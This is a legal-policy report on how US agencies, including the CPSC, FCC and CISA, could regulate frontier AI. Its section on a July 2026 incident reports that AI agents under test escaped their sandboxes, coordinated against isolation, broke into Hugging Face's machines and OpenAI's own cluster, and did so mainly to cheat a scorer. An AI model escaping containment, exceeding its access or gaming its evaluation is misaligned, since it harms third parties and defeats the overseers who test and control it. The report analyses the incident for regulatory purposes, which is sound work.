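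A court can strike down the agency's rule even when the hazard is familiar. In 2022 the agency issued a rule that essentially prohibited cords on custom-made window coverings, because cords can strangle young children. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit vacated the rule on September 12, 2023. According to Justia's *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. CPSC* (2023), the agency had violated the notice-and-comment requirements, wrongly relied on certain data in its cost-benefit analysis and chosen an arbitrary effective date. Public Citizen's *DC Circuit Vacates CPSC Rule on Window Covering Cords* explains that the agency violated the comment requirements by not disclosing some of the injury data it relied on.

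Product Safety Letter's *Court Vacates CPSC Rule on Custom Window Coverings over Process* (2023) reports that the judges accepted the agency's analysis of the industry's voluntary 2018 standard and that the agency could still issue a replacement rule. FDA Law Blog's *CPSC Decision Highlights Some Don’ts of Agency Rulemaking* adds that the commissioners went ahead against their own lawyers' advice, so better procedure might have saved the rule.

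The disclosure problem would be worse for an AI rule. The agency defended its secrecy partly on privacy grounds, and the best evidence about a chatbot would often be someone's private conversations. The agency would also have far fewer recorded injuries than it had for window cords.

### What the agency has said about software

CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (2021), a staff report that the commissioners never reviewed or accepted, found no statute authorizing the agency to regulate AI specifically. It concluded that consumer products with AI "integrated into them" are within the agency's authority. The staff were particularly concerned about AI responsible for a product's safety functions. They also listed the risk that a product will change after sale as it adapts to data and updates. Outside experts at a March 2021 agency forum warned that such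 changes make a product harder to evaluate after an accident.

Feldman's speech is consistent with this. He claimed "clear and sufficient" authority over physical hazards from toys that include AI and said he was looking to industry to set standards. Neither document claims authority over a model sold on its own.

States have gone further on toys. In December 2026, New York's governor signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots, and California has a four-year moratorium. A bill in Congress would also ban chatbots in toys, according to the National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety*.

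### The Commission in late 2026

The Act provides for five commissioners. President Trump fired the three Democrats in May 2025, although the Act allows removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. A district court reinstated them in June, but in July the Supreme Court suspended that ruling in *Trump v. Boyle*. *Trump v. Slaughter* then gave the President power to remove FTC commissioners at will, and on September 22, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the CPSC firings (Bicycle Retailer's *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026)).

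For about a year, Peter Feldman was the only commissioner at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). In August 2025, shortly before his last colleague resigned, the two of them had voted to delegate nearly all of the Commission's authority to the chairman. No court had ruled on whether the delegation was legal when Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions* described it, while Feldman was still the only commissioner. A company that received an order during that year might still try to challenge it by arguing that the delegation was illegal.

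The Commission regained its quorum on September 8, 2026, when Brien Lorenze joined Feldman and Karen Sessions, who had taken office in August (CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026)). All three are Republicans, the most that the Act allows from one party. The Commission can issue rules again, but it may not keep its quorum. Feldman's term expired in October, and Trump nominated him on November 10 for a new term and the permanent chairmanship (Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026)). If the Senate does not confirm him, he can stay only until October 2027. The other two could then act for six months before the Commission lost its quorum again, which might interrupt an AI rule begun in 2027.

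The agency is also shrinking. It had about 545 employees in fiscal year 2024, and its 2026 budget request provided for 459. The request asked for $135 million, down from about $151 million. Feldman pointed to a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025 as evidence that the agency is doing well, but former staff fear that it is weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026). More recalls of imported toys and appliances would be little evidence that the agency could evaluate a frontier model. The Trump administration has proposed moving the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, which would require an act of Congress.

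## How far the Communications Act reaches AI services

An AI model that isn't a physical article may still be part of a service, and the Communications Act of 1934 covers services. It gives the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authority over interstate communication by wire and radio, including phone networks, broadcasting and satellites. How much the FCC can require of these businesses varies widely, depending mainly on how the Act classifies what they sell.

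### Telecommunications service or information service

Under the Act, "telecommunications" means sending information that the user chooses, between points that the user specifies, without changing its form or content. A company that offers this to the public for a fee provides a telecommunications service. The standard example is an ordinary phone call. An information service offers customers a way to generate, store, transform, retrieve or otherwise handle information "via telecommunications".

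A chatbot is plainly not a telecommunications service, because it responds to a customer's question with new text instead of transmitting the question unchanged. Nor is a programming interface through which a business sends contracts to a model and receives summaries. Both generate and transform information, so if either fits one of the two definitions, it is an information service.

Providers of telecommunications services are common carriers under Title II of the Act. Their charges and practices must be just and reasonable, and the FCC can write rules to enforce this. Information services come under Title I, which contains the FCC's general powers but imposes almost no duties on companies. A drawback of moving chatbots into Title II is that the FTC could lose authority over them, since section 5 of the FTC Act exempts common carriers.

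An AI service may not even be an information service. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* points out that the definition requires delivery "via telecommunications". Chatbots reach people over broadband, which courts now treat as an information service itself, so that requirement may not be met. This argument probably goes too far, because the definition requires telecommunications, not a telecommunications *service*, and broadband still includes transmission even when the law classifies the whole package as an information service. The FCC gains little either way, because a chatbot that was neither an information service nor a telecommunications service would be even harder for it to regulate.

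### Four classifications of broadband in ten years

The line between the two categories became important because of net neutrality, the policy that internet providers should not block or slow lawful traffic. The FCC needed Title II to impose strict net neutrality rules, so it reclassified internet service each time its policy changed.

| Year | Decision | Broadband is |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FCC adopts net neutrality rules | A telecommunications service |
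| 2018 | FCC repeals them | An information service |
| 2024 | FCC restores them | A telecommunications service |
| 2025 | Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit sets aside the 2024 order | An information service |

The D.C. Circuit deferred to the FCC under *Chevron* and upheld both of the first two classifications, even though they contradicted each other. The Sixth Circuit ruled after *Loper Bright*, so it had to interpret the Act for itself. In January 2025 it held that a provider offers an information service if it gives customers the capability to retrieve or process information, even when other companies supply the information.

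A future FCC therefore can't restore Title II for broadband just by changing its mind while that decision stands. The decision also makes a Title II theory for AI close to hopeless. An internet provider didn't qualify as offering a telecommunications service even though it arguably carries other people's data, and a frontier developer mostly sends its customers text that its own model produced.

### The FCC's ancillary power

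Section 4(i) in Title I lets the FCC make rules "necessary in the execution of its functions", and courts have read this as a power to regulate some things that the Act does not mention. In 1968, the Supreme Court let the FCC regulate cable television on this basis, because cable could undermine the local broadcasting that Congress had told the agency to look after.

Lawyers call this ancillary power. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the D.C. Circuit stated two conditions for using it:

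1. The FCC's general authority over communication by wire and radio covers the subject.
2. The rule is reasonably ancillary to a responsibility that Congress has actually given the FCC.

That case concerned the "broadcast flag", a code in digital television signals that limited redistribution of a program. The FCC had ordered manufacturers to build receivers that followed the code. The court struck down the order under the first condition because it controlled what a receiver did after the broadcast had arrived, and the FCC's authority over communication did not extend to everything a device might do at other times.

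The second condition decided *Comcast v. FCC* (2010). The FCC had acted against Comcast for interfering with customers' file-sharing traffic. Comcast conceded that its internet service involved communication by wire, so the FCC had to identify a responsibility that the order would help it carry out. The FCC relied mainly on Congress's statements of policy for the internet. The court held that such statements do not by themselves give the agency a responsibility, and that the FCC needed a provision that did.

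Now suppose the FCC ordered frontier developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The answer depends on the incident.

| Incident | Is it communication by wire or radio? | Which FCC responsibility would the report serve? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Doubtful, since the duty concerns stored files | None | Fails |
| A developer's agents break into another company over the internet | Arguably | None that is obvious | Probably fails |
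| A model places thousands of illegal phone calls | Yes | Enforcing the robocall law | Plausible |
| A model disrupts emergency calls | Yes | Keeping 911 working | Plausible, and the FCC's best case |

Even the last row is uncertain, because phone companies already have to report serious outages to the FCC, and a developer could argue that those reports are enough. The FCC would answer that a phone company may know that its network failed without knowing that an AI agent caused the failure. That seems a good reason for a narrow reporting duty, but it wouldn't justify requiring reports about stolen weights or dangerous biological knowledge.

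The Act provides weaker support for the other three sample duties. A developer could cite the broadcast flag case almost directly against a duty to test a model before release, because the model has not yet communicated with any customer. The same objection applies to a duty to secure weights in a data center. An order to withhold a model would also face the major questions doctrine, since the FCC would be deriving a licensing power over a whole industry from a clause about carrying out its functions.

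### AI-generated voices in phone calls

The FCC has much firmer authority when AI is used in something it already regulates. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, after calls imitating Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters to skip the presidential primary, the FCC unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" (Help Net Security's *AI-generated voices in robocalls now illegal* (2024)). Callers who use them therefore need the recipient's prior consent, which must be in writing for telemarketing.

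The FCC issued a declaratory ruling, which states how the agency reads existing law, so it needed no new statute or rule. The ruling took effect at once and governs the people who make robocalls. A developer that sells a voice model does not usually violate the law when a customer uses it for a robocall, so the ruling is of little use as a model safety measure.

Courts are also less bound by such rulings than they were in 2024. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a medical practice sued under the same law over unsolicited faxes. While the case was pending, the FCC decided that the law did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts treated that decision as binding. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that a trial court in an enforcement suit must interpret the statute for itself and give the agency's view only appropriate respect.

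The AI voice ruling should survive this decision. "Artificial" is an ordinary word, and a synthetic voice is artificial on almost any reading. The text isn't limited to crude machines and recordings, though a caller might argue that Congress had those in mind in 1991, not software that can hold a conversation. The decision would matter much more if the FCC issued a declaratory ruling that stretched the Act to cover frontier developers, because a developer could ignore that ruling, wait for an enforcement suit and ask the trial judge to reject it.

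Two FCC proposals from 2024 went a little further. One would have required callers to disclose their use of AI, and defined an AI-generated call broadly enough to include calls and texts produced with large language models, according to Mondaq's *FCC Continues Focus On AI, Targeting Robocalls And Political Advertisements*. The other would have required disclosure of AI in political advertisements on television and radio. An FCC spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the second proposal contained the "maximum transparency standards that the commission can enforce under its jurisdiction". It left out online advertisements, so the FCC evidently thought its authority depended on who was broadcasting rather than on the technology used.

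The agency can also loosen these rules. In August 2026, the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked for a waiver to let political groups use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to cellphones. The group said this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages, while Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation" (KSAT, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). The FCC invited comments but said on October 20 that it did not intend to change the rules before the midterm elections (Cole, *FCC Making 'Zero' Plans To Ease Political Robocall Rules*, 2026).

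### Conditions on licenses and equipment

Broadcasters, mobile phone companies and satellite operators need FCC licenses, and the agency can attach conditions to those licenses that serve the public interest. It could probably require a phone company to test an AI system before using it to route emergency calls. The phone company would then demand test results from its supplier, so an AI developer might have to meet the condition to keep the customer. But nobody needs an FCC license to train a model or sell access to it, so the agency can't use licensing to impose a general safety condition on developers.

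The FCC's authority over equipment can affect AI companies indirectly. Devices that emit radio waves need FCC authorization, mainly to prevent interference. Under laws enacted in 2020 and 2021, the FCC also keeps a list of communications equipment and services that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk, and it refuses to authorize new equipment on the list. *Network Group Worries FCC Regs Could Hinder AI Growth* (Cole, September 2026) reported a complaint that the FCC's latest restrictions on foreign equipment could slow the building of AI networks.

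Besides hardware, the list includes antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A foreign model built into network equipment might conceivably be added. However, listing mainly blocks federal subsidies and equipment approvals, so it would not stop a developer from offering the same model on a website.

### The instruction in Executive Order 14365

The Trump administration became interested in using the FCC to override state AI laws. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the FCC to evaluate whether those laws interfere with the agency's work under the Communications Act. TechFreedom (2025) called this role "outsized". The plan barely mentions communications networks.

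In September 2025, the FCC opened an inquiry into state and local rules that slow the building of wired networks. It also asked whether it should look at "state or local laws seeking to govern or limit uses of AI". It invited commenters to suggest legal theories for its authority and to give examples of state rules that limit how network companies use AI (Regulatory Oversight).

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, went beyond network companies. Section 6 requires the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt "a Federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that displaces conflicting state laws. Such a standard would resemble the first sample duty, but the order's main purpose is to replace state requirements. The chairman must start within 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws, which the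 order required by March 11, 2026.

FCC Chairman Brendan Carr welcomed the instruction. On December 17 he told senators, "We're going to initiate a proceeding. We're open-minded on where that goes" (FedScoop). At a trade show in January he said that states had introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in a year and that a startup can't "hire 50 lawyers just to deploy a product" (Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026)).

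Commerce had not published its evaluation by mid-April, according to Proskauer's *What President Trump’s AI Executive Order 14365 Means For Employers* (2026). It was still unpublished on June 22, when a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF, 2026) described the FCC as "in limbo". Without Commerce's list, the FCC's 90-day period had not begun, though the order does not stop the agency from starting early.

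The FCC did move ahead on networks. In June 2026, Carr proposed a 120-day limit on local reviews of wired network projects and restrictions on local fees, which Scarato (2026) criticized in *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr's Latest Reckless Proposal to Strip Local Authority*. These measures could speed up connections to data centers, but they would not set a disclosure standard for models. The FCC does not appear to have opened the AI proceeding by the end of November. By then, the main attempts to override state AI laws were the executive order itself, a White House framework for legislation and a policy statement proposed by the FTC (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

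### Supporters and opponents of FCC preemption

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, a trade association for network and technology companies, backed the FCC's inquiry. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) quotes INCOMPAS defending the idea as "targeted in that it does not regulate AI models writ large". The association was concerned that state laws might stop a network company from using AI to manage traffic or detect fraud.

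That concern is reasonable and is also the best legal argument available, because it starts with companies the FCC does regulate. But it does not support the standard described in the executive order, which would regulate AI models in general.

Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including Republicans from Tennessee and Utah, opposed the FCC. They argued that the agency could not plausibly claim power over decisions made by software unless it was ready to "regulate the entire economy", including self-driving cars and legal practice. They also objected that nobody could comment properly because the FCC had not said which state laws it might override. The FCC could easily fix the second problem by issuing a more specific proposal, but it can't resolve the first by itself because that objection is about its authority.

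Carr's theory relies on section 253 of the Act, which covers state laws that prohibit, or have the effect of prohibiting, a company from providing a *telecommunications service*. He has described the section more broadly, as letting the FCC act when a state prohibits the deployment of "modern infrastructure". A state law that banned automated systems from phone networks might come close to what the section covers, but a law that makes a frontier developer publish its safety plans does not prevent anyone from offering phone service.

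Public Knowledge considered several other provisions and found none convincing. The most promising was section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which directs the FCC to encourage the deployment of advanced networks. But the FCC decided in its 2018 order that this section only states a policy and grants no power. The agency could reverse that view, but a court would no longer defer to the new reading. Expanding broadband access also has little to do with whether an AI developer discloses its test results.

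### Why the FCC can't preempt what it can't regulate

Federal law overrides conflicting state law. A valid agency rule can too, but only if the agency has authority over the subject. In its 2018 order, the FCC tried to stop states from adopting their own net neutrality rules, but it lacked the authority to do so because the same order gave up its Title II authority over broadband.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's repeal of its net neutrality rules but threw out its attempt to bar all state net neutrality rules. The FCC had argued that leaving broadband largely unregulated was a federal policy that state rules would conflict with. The court replied that where the agency lacks authority to regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law". California then enforced its own net neutrality law, and in 2022 a federal appeals court refused to block it.

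A reasonable counterargument is that Congress may want a service to be free of all regulation, and 50 state regimes would defeat that aim. One judge dissented in *Mozilla* on roughly this ground. In 2018, another federal appeals court blocked Minnesota's regulation of an internet phone service because it conflicted with a federal policy of leaving information services unregulated. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision, but Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, doubted that a policy of nonregulation counts as law that can override state law. The question is still disputed for broadband. In September 2026, a cable industry group argued that the FCC could stop states from regulating broadband prices (Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*).

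The FCC would be in a worse position on AI than it was in *Mozilla*, because broadband is at least communication by wire and the FCC had regulated it before. If the agency declared AI models to be unregulated information services, it would be giving up power it never had. If it instead adopted a binding disclosure standard to create a federal rule that state laws could conflict with, it would have to show that the Act lets it impose reporting duties on developers. Its ancillary power almost certainly does not extend that far.

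If the proceeding ever takes place, it will therefore most likely produce a voluntary standard or a report asking Congress to act. Neither would displace a state law, but Congress could do so directly. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would bar states from adding new obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, however, one of its sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

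### Section 606(c) and the President's emergency power

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act gives emergency powers to the President instead of the FCC. Once he has proclaimed a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, and considers action necessary for national security or defense, he may suspend the FCC's rules for stations and devices. He may also close the stations and devices, or let a government department use or control them in return for just compensation.

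The power covers two kinds of target: stations for radio communication, and devices that can emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The Institute for Law & AI considered whether the second phrase could reach the data centers that run frontier models. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Computer chips switch billions of times a second and give off some radiation in this range.
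2. A computer running a capable model can help someone navigate over long distances.
3. So a data center full of these computers consists of devices that the President may close or take over in an emergency.

Each step in this argument is literally true or nearly so, but a court would probably reject the conclusion. Congress added the language about devices in 1951, when it feared that enemy aircraft and missiles would find American cities by following radio signals from them. A device counted as a navigational aid because of the radiation it emitted. A data center's stray emissions are useless to a pilot five miles away, and a model that can read a map doesn't help with navigation by emitting radiation.

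The literal reading is also too broad. Almost every phone, laptop and modern car emits radio waves and can give directions, so this reading would let the President shut down all of them under a clause about homing beacons. The Supreme Court's tariff decision shows that a statute does not get a more generous reading because Congress wrote it for emergencies. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman used section 606 to control radio stations, but no President has used it against computers, and the Institute for Law & AI called its use against AI "completely unprecedented".

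Section 606(d) fits data centers a little better, because it covers facilities for *wire* communication and modern data centers depend on fiber-optic cables. But it requires a war or threat of war involving the United States, and a general national emergency is not enough. A developer could also argue that a building where computers produce answers is not a facility for communication merely because cables connect it to customers.

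Even if a court accepted one of these readings, the power would be a clumsy way to withdraw a model. It applies to machines and buildings, and a developer can run copies of the same model in many of them. Closing a shared data center would also cut off hospitals, banks and other customers that had never used the model. The section gives no power to require a test, a report or an audit from the developer.

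## Critical infrastructure and cyber incident reporting

Congress has already enacted a duty much like the first sample duty. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in important industries to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps companies defend their networks. Congress ordered CISA to write the reporting rule, so CISA wouldn't have to rely on a vague clause for this power, as the FCC would. But the rule is not yet in force, and the Act concerns attacks on a company's own systems, so it doesn't cover many of the dangers of frontier models.

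### Who must report, and what

A "covered entity" that experiences a "covered cyber incident" must report it. Govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* sets an outer limit on what each term can cover and leaves the details to CISA's rule.

A covered entity must be in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors listed in Presidential Policy Directive 21, issued in 2013, and must also meet the definition in CISA's rule. CISA has to base that definition on how much harm disrupting the entity could cause, how likely attackers are to target it, and how much breaking into it would help someone disrupt critical infrastructure. For the last factor, the Act mentions access to "penetration testing tools or techniques", and a model that can break into computers fits that phrase fairly well.

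A cyber incident must actually jeopardize an information system or the information on it. Imminent danger isn't enough. The incident must also be substantial, which at a minimum means one of the following:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a serious effect on the safety of operational systems;
- a disruption of business or industrial operations;
- unauthorized access or disruption that comes through a compromised cloud provider, another outside host or the supply chain.

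A covered entity has 72 hours to report a covered incident to CISA, starting when it reasonably believes the incident has occurred, and CISA can't set a shorter deadline. An entity that pays a ransom has 24 hours to report the payment, even if the attack was too small to report by itself. Covered entities must also preserve the relevant data and send updates until the incident is over. An entity that must already send a similar report to another federal agency can skip the one to CISA only if the two agencies have an agreement to share reports.

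### Subpoenas and legal protection

If a company fails to report, CISA first asks it for the information. If CISA receives no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena, which the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce. The Act sets no fine for a late report. Its enforcement section also requires CISA to consider how hard it was for the company to tell whether a covered incident had occurred.

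Congress tried to limit the legal risk of reporting. Reports are exempt from freedom-of-information laws, and the company can designate them as proprietary. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report or use the report as evidence against it. Regulators generally can't base an enforcement action on information obtained solely through a report. The FTC therefore couldn't build an unfairness case on a developer's report to CISA, though it could demand the same facts through its own investigation. A company that waits for a subpoena loses some of this protection, because CISA may pass subpoenaed information to prosecutors or regulators.

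### The rule in December 2026

CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024, and the Act gave it 18 months to issue the final one. It missed that deadline and then a target of September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), CISA sent the final rule on October 1 to the White House office that reviews regulations, which was still reviewing it on November 11. CISA does not appear to have published the final rule by early December, so the rule's contents are unknown and no private company has a duty under the Act yet. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, for now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and everyone else may do so voluntarily.

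The 2024 proposal is the best indication of what is coming. A company that meets either of its two tests would have to report.

The rule would apply to any company in the 16 sectors that exceeds the federal size limit for a small business, which varies by industry. For software publishers, the limit was $47 million in annual receipts when CISA proposed the rule.

Some smaller companies would also have to report because of what they do. In information technology, these include companies that knowingly supply the federal government and makers of software that runs with elevated privileges or has privileged access to computing resources. A company could meet a sector's criteria without belonging to that sector (Mondaq, *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*).

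CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 entities. Businesses and members of Congress called that too broad, and the agency has said it was considering ways to reduce the burden. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. The final version may well be narrower. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

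The major questions doctrine poses little threat to this rule because Congress expressly required the reports. The size test is easier to challenge. A company could argue that CISA had to base its definition on consequences, likely targets and effects on infrastructure, and that annual receipts measure none of these directly. CISA would answer that disrupting a large company usually does more harm. This is reasonable, but a court might want more evidence for it in some sectors than in others.

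### Whether a frontier developer is a covered entity

CISA's proposed incident reporting rule would almost certainly cover frontier AI developers. Information technology is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and selling businesses access to a model is an information technology service on any ordinary reading. A developer with billions in revenue would easily meet the rule's size test. If CISA dropped that test, the sector criteria would still cover most frontier developers, because they sell to federal agencies or offer coding agents that can run commands on a customer's machine. A young lab with a powerful model but few customers might meet neither test.

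Even after *Loper Bright*, a court should respect CISA's definition of a covered entity, because the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act expressly leaves that definition to the agency, within the 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

Naming AI as a seventeenth sector would therefore change little for the large developers. A designation mostly gives the industry a lead federal agency and a forum for planning, and does not impose duties by itself. CISA would still have to amend its rule through notice and comment to add criteria for AI companies.

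A new sector for AI could create a legal problem. The Act refers to sectors "as defined in" a 2013 directive, and a developer could argue that this wording fixed the list when the Act became law. The government could reply that the directive provides for changes to the list, so a sector added later still fits the definition. Treating AI as part of the existing information technology sector would avoid the dispute. The government took a similar approach in 2017, when it placed election systems in the existing government facilities sector.

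### Stolen model weights

The Act handles theft well. For the following cases, assume that the final rule resembles the proposal and covers the developer.

If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights from a developer's servers, the developer has lost the confidentiality of some of its most valuable information and would have to report the theft within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. The result should be the same if an employee copies the weights without permission or if the thief gets in through the developer's cloud provider.

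The report would describe the affected systems, the flaws the thief exploited, the defenses in place and the kind of information taken. The statute does not require it to cover what the stolen model can do, though that largely determines how worried the government should be. CISA could request that information afterwards, or the developer could volunteer it.

A failed attempt to steal a model's weights is not a cyber incident under the Act if it never actually endangered them, so it would probably go unreported. Distillation, in which a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, would probably go unreported too. It may break the terms of service, but it is most likely not a cyber incident, because the developer's systems work as intended and the weights are not taken.

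### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, starting on July 8, agents reached the public internet through an internal software service, then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

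METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They did not examine the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or how the company handled the incident, so the only account of those events comes from OpenAI.

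Hugging Face clearly had a substantial incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on July 16 that an intruder had reached internal datasets and service credentials, and that the company had told law enforcement. If the rule had been in force, the company would have had to report to CISA if it met the size test or one of the sector tests. Telling law enforcement would not have met this requirement without a sharing agreement.

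But Hugging Face did not yet know which model had carried out the attack, so its report to CISA would have described a break-in by an autonomous AI system without identifying whose system it was.

OpenAI would not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The Act requires a report from the entity that "experiences" the incident, and the systems and stolen data belonged to Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, told Hugging Face and announced its involvement the next day. In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) mentioned notices to affected companies but no report to a government agency.

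OpenAI may have owed a report about its own systems, however. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and reached credentials for its cloud services. The company could try three defenses:

- *It was a test.* The Act excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner, which protects hired penetration testers. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack test targets, though, and it called what they did to its infrastructure unintended.
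- *The agents belonged to OpenAI.* The proposal covers only events that happen "without lawful authority", and it is unclear whether a company's own software can lack authority on the company's own machines. A faulty program that deletes a database looks like an accident. Agents that forge administrator credentials look more like an employee who breaks into the server room.
- *The harm was minor.* OpenAI found no effect on customer data or on its products. Full control of a research cluster still seems serious enough to count as a substantial loss of confidentiality or integrity.

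OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident, but a careful lawyer could have advised otherwise. The report would have had to identify whoever the company believed responsible, so CISA would have learned about the agents. Any duty to report would have arisen because the agents had also harmed OpenAI, their owner.

The reporting deadline depends on what a company reasonably believes, so a company that is slow to connect its alerts may get more time. On July 5, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the internal software service, and they took it offline. If that was a covered incident and OpenAI reasonably believed so that day, its report was due on July 8, three days before the agents first ran code at Hugging Face. But the leaders who handled the July 5 problem did not know how extensively the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning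 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

Even a prompt report would have had limited effect. CISA could have asked questions and warned other companies, but it had no power to order OpenAI to stop the tests.

### A dangerous capability with no intrusion

A developer might find during testing that an unreleased model can take over a simulated hospital network or guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The Act does not require the developer to report either finding, however alarming, because no real system is in actual jeopardy.

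The developer could still report a test result to CISA voluntarily, but the Act's section on voluntary reports covers cyber incidents and ransom payments, not test results. The developer couldn't be sure that the legal protections for reports would apply, so its lawyers would have a reason to advise against reporting.

The main gap in the 2022 Act for frontier AI is that it requires a company to report only what has happened to itself. A developer would have to disclose the theft of its model, but not that the model had attacked someone else or could do so. The consumer product law, by contrast, requires a manufacturer to report that its product may hurt other people.

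CISA can't close this gap by rule. It has wide discretion over which entities and incidents to cover, but the statute limits reporting to incidents "experienced by a covered entity", and a court would enforce that limit without needing the major questions doctrine. CISA could make the existing reports more useful by requiring victims to say whether an AI agent appeared to carry out the attack. A duty to report dangerous capabilities would need other authority, such as the Defense Production Act or, if enacted, one of the AI bills pending in Congress.

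### Disclosure to investors

Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required public companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The Attorney General can postpone disclosure if disclosing the incident would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

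| | 2022 Act, once the rule is in force | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Covered entities | Companies that file reports with the SEC |
| Deadline | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | Four business days after a finding of materiality |
| Audience | CISA, confidentially | The public |
| Purpose | Help defenders | Inform investors |

The SEC rule has much the same gap. It defines an incident as an unauthorized event on or through the company's own systems that jeopardizes those systems or the information in them. If a public company's agents broke into another business, other disclosure rules might require the company to tell investors about the resulting lawsuits or costs, but it could leave a technically serious attack out of its filings if the financial effect was small. Theft of a leading model's weights would very likely be material for a company that depends on selling access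 to that model, but might not be for a conglomerate with many other businesses. Privately held developers do not have to make these disclosures.

### Voluntary sharing under the 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other or with the government. If a developer's model finds a flaw in widely used software, or the developer catches hackers using its model, the law reduces the legal risk of sharing the technical details. Sharing is voluntary, and the law is not designed for reports about biological weapons or a model's tendency to deceive.

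The future of the cyber information-sharing law is uncertain. It was originally due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has extended it for short periods, most recently to December 11, 2026. It has lapsed twice so far, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The House included an extension through 2035 in its annual defense bill, along with a statutory definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations support the extension. A Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed in July. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

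A lapse would leave the 2022 Act in place, but companies that lost their protection for sharing would have less reason to tell the government about threats that the reporting rule doesn't cover.

### Agencies that can require security

CISA can collect reports, but it has no general power to tell private companies how to secure their systems. It regulated security at high-risk chemical plants until Congress let that program expire in July 2023. Other agencies can impose security requirements on particular industries, and the 2022 Act expressly leaves those powers intact.

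| Agency | Operators | Form of the security duty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | The high-voltage electricity grid | Binding standards drafted by an industry body |
| Transportation Security Administration | Pipelines, railways, airlines and airports | Regulations and emergency directives |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nuclear power plants | Regulations and license conditions |
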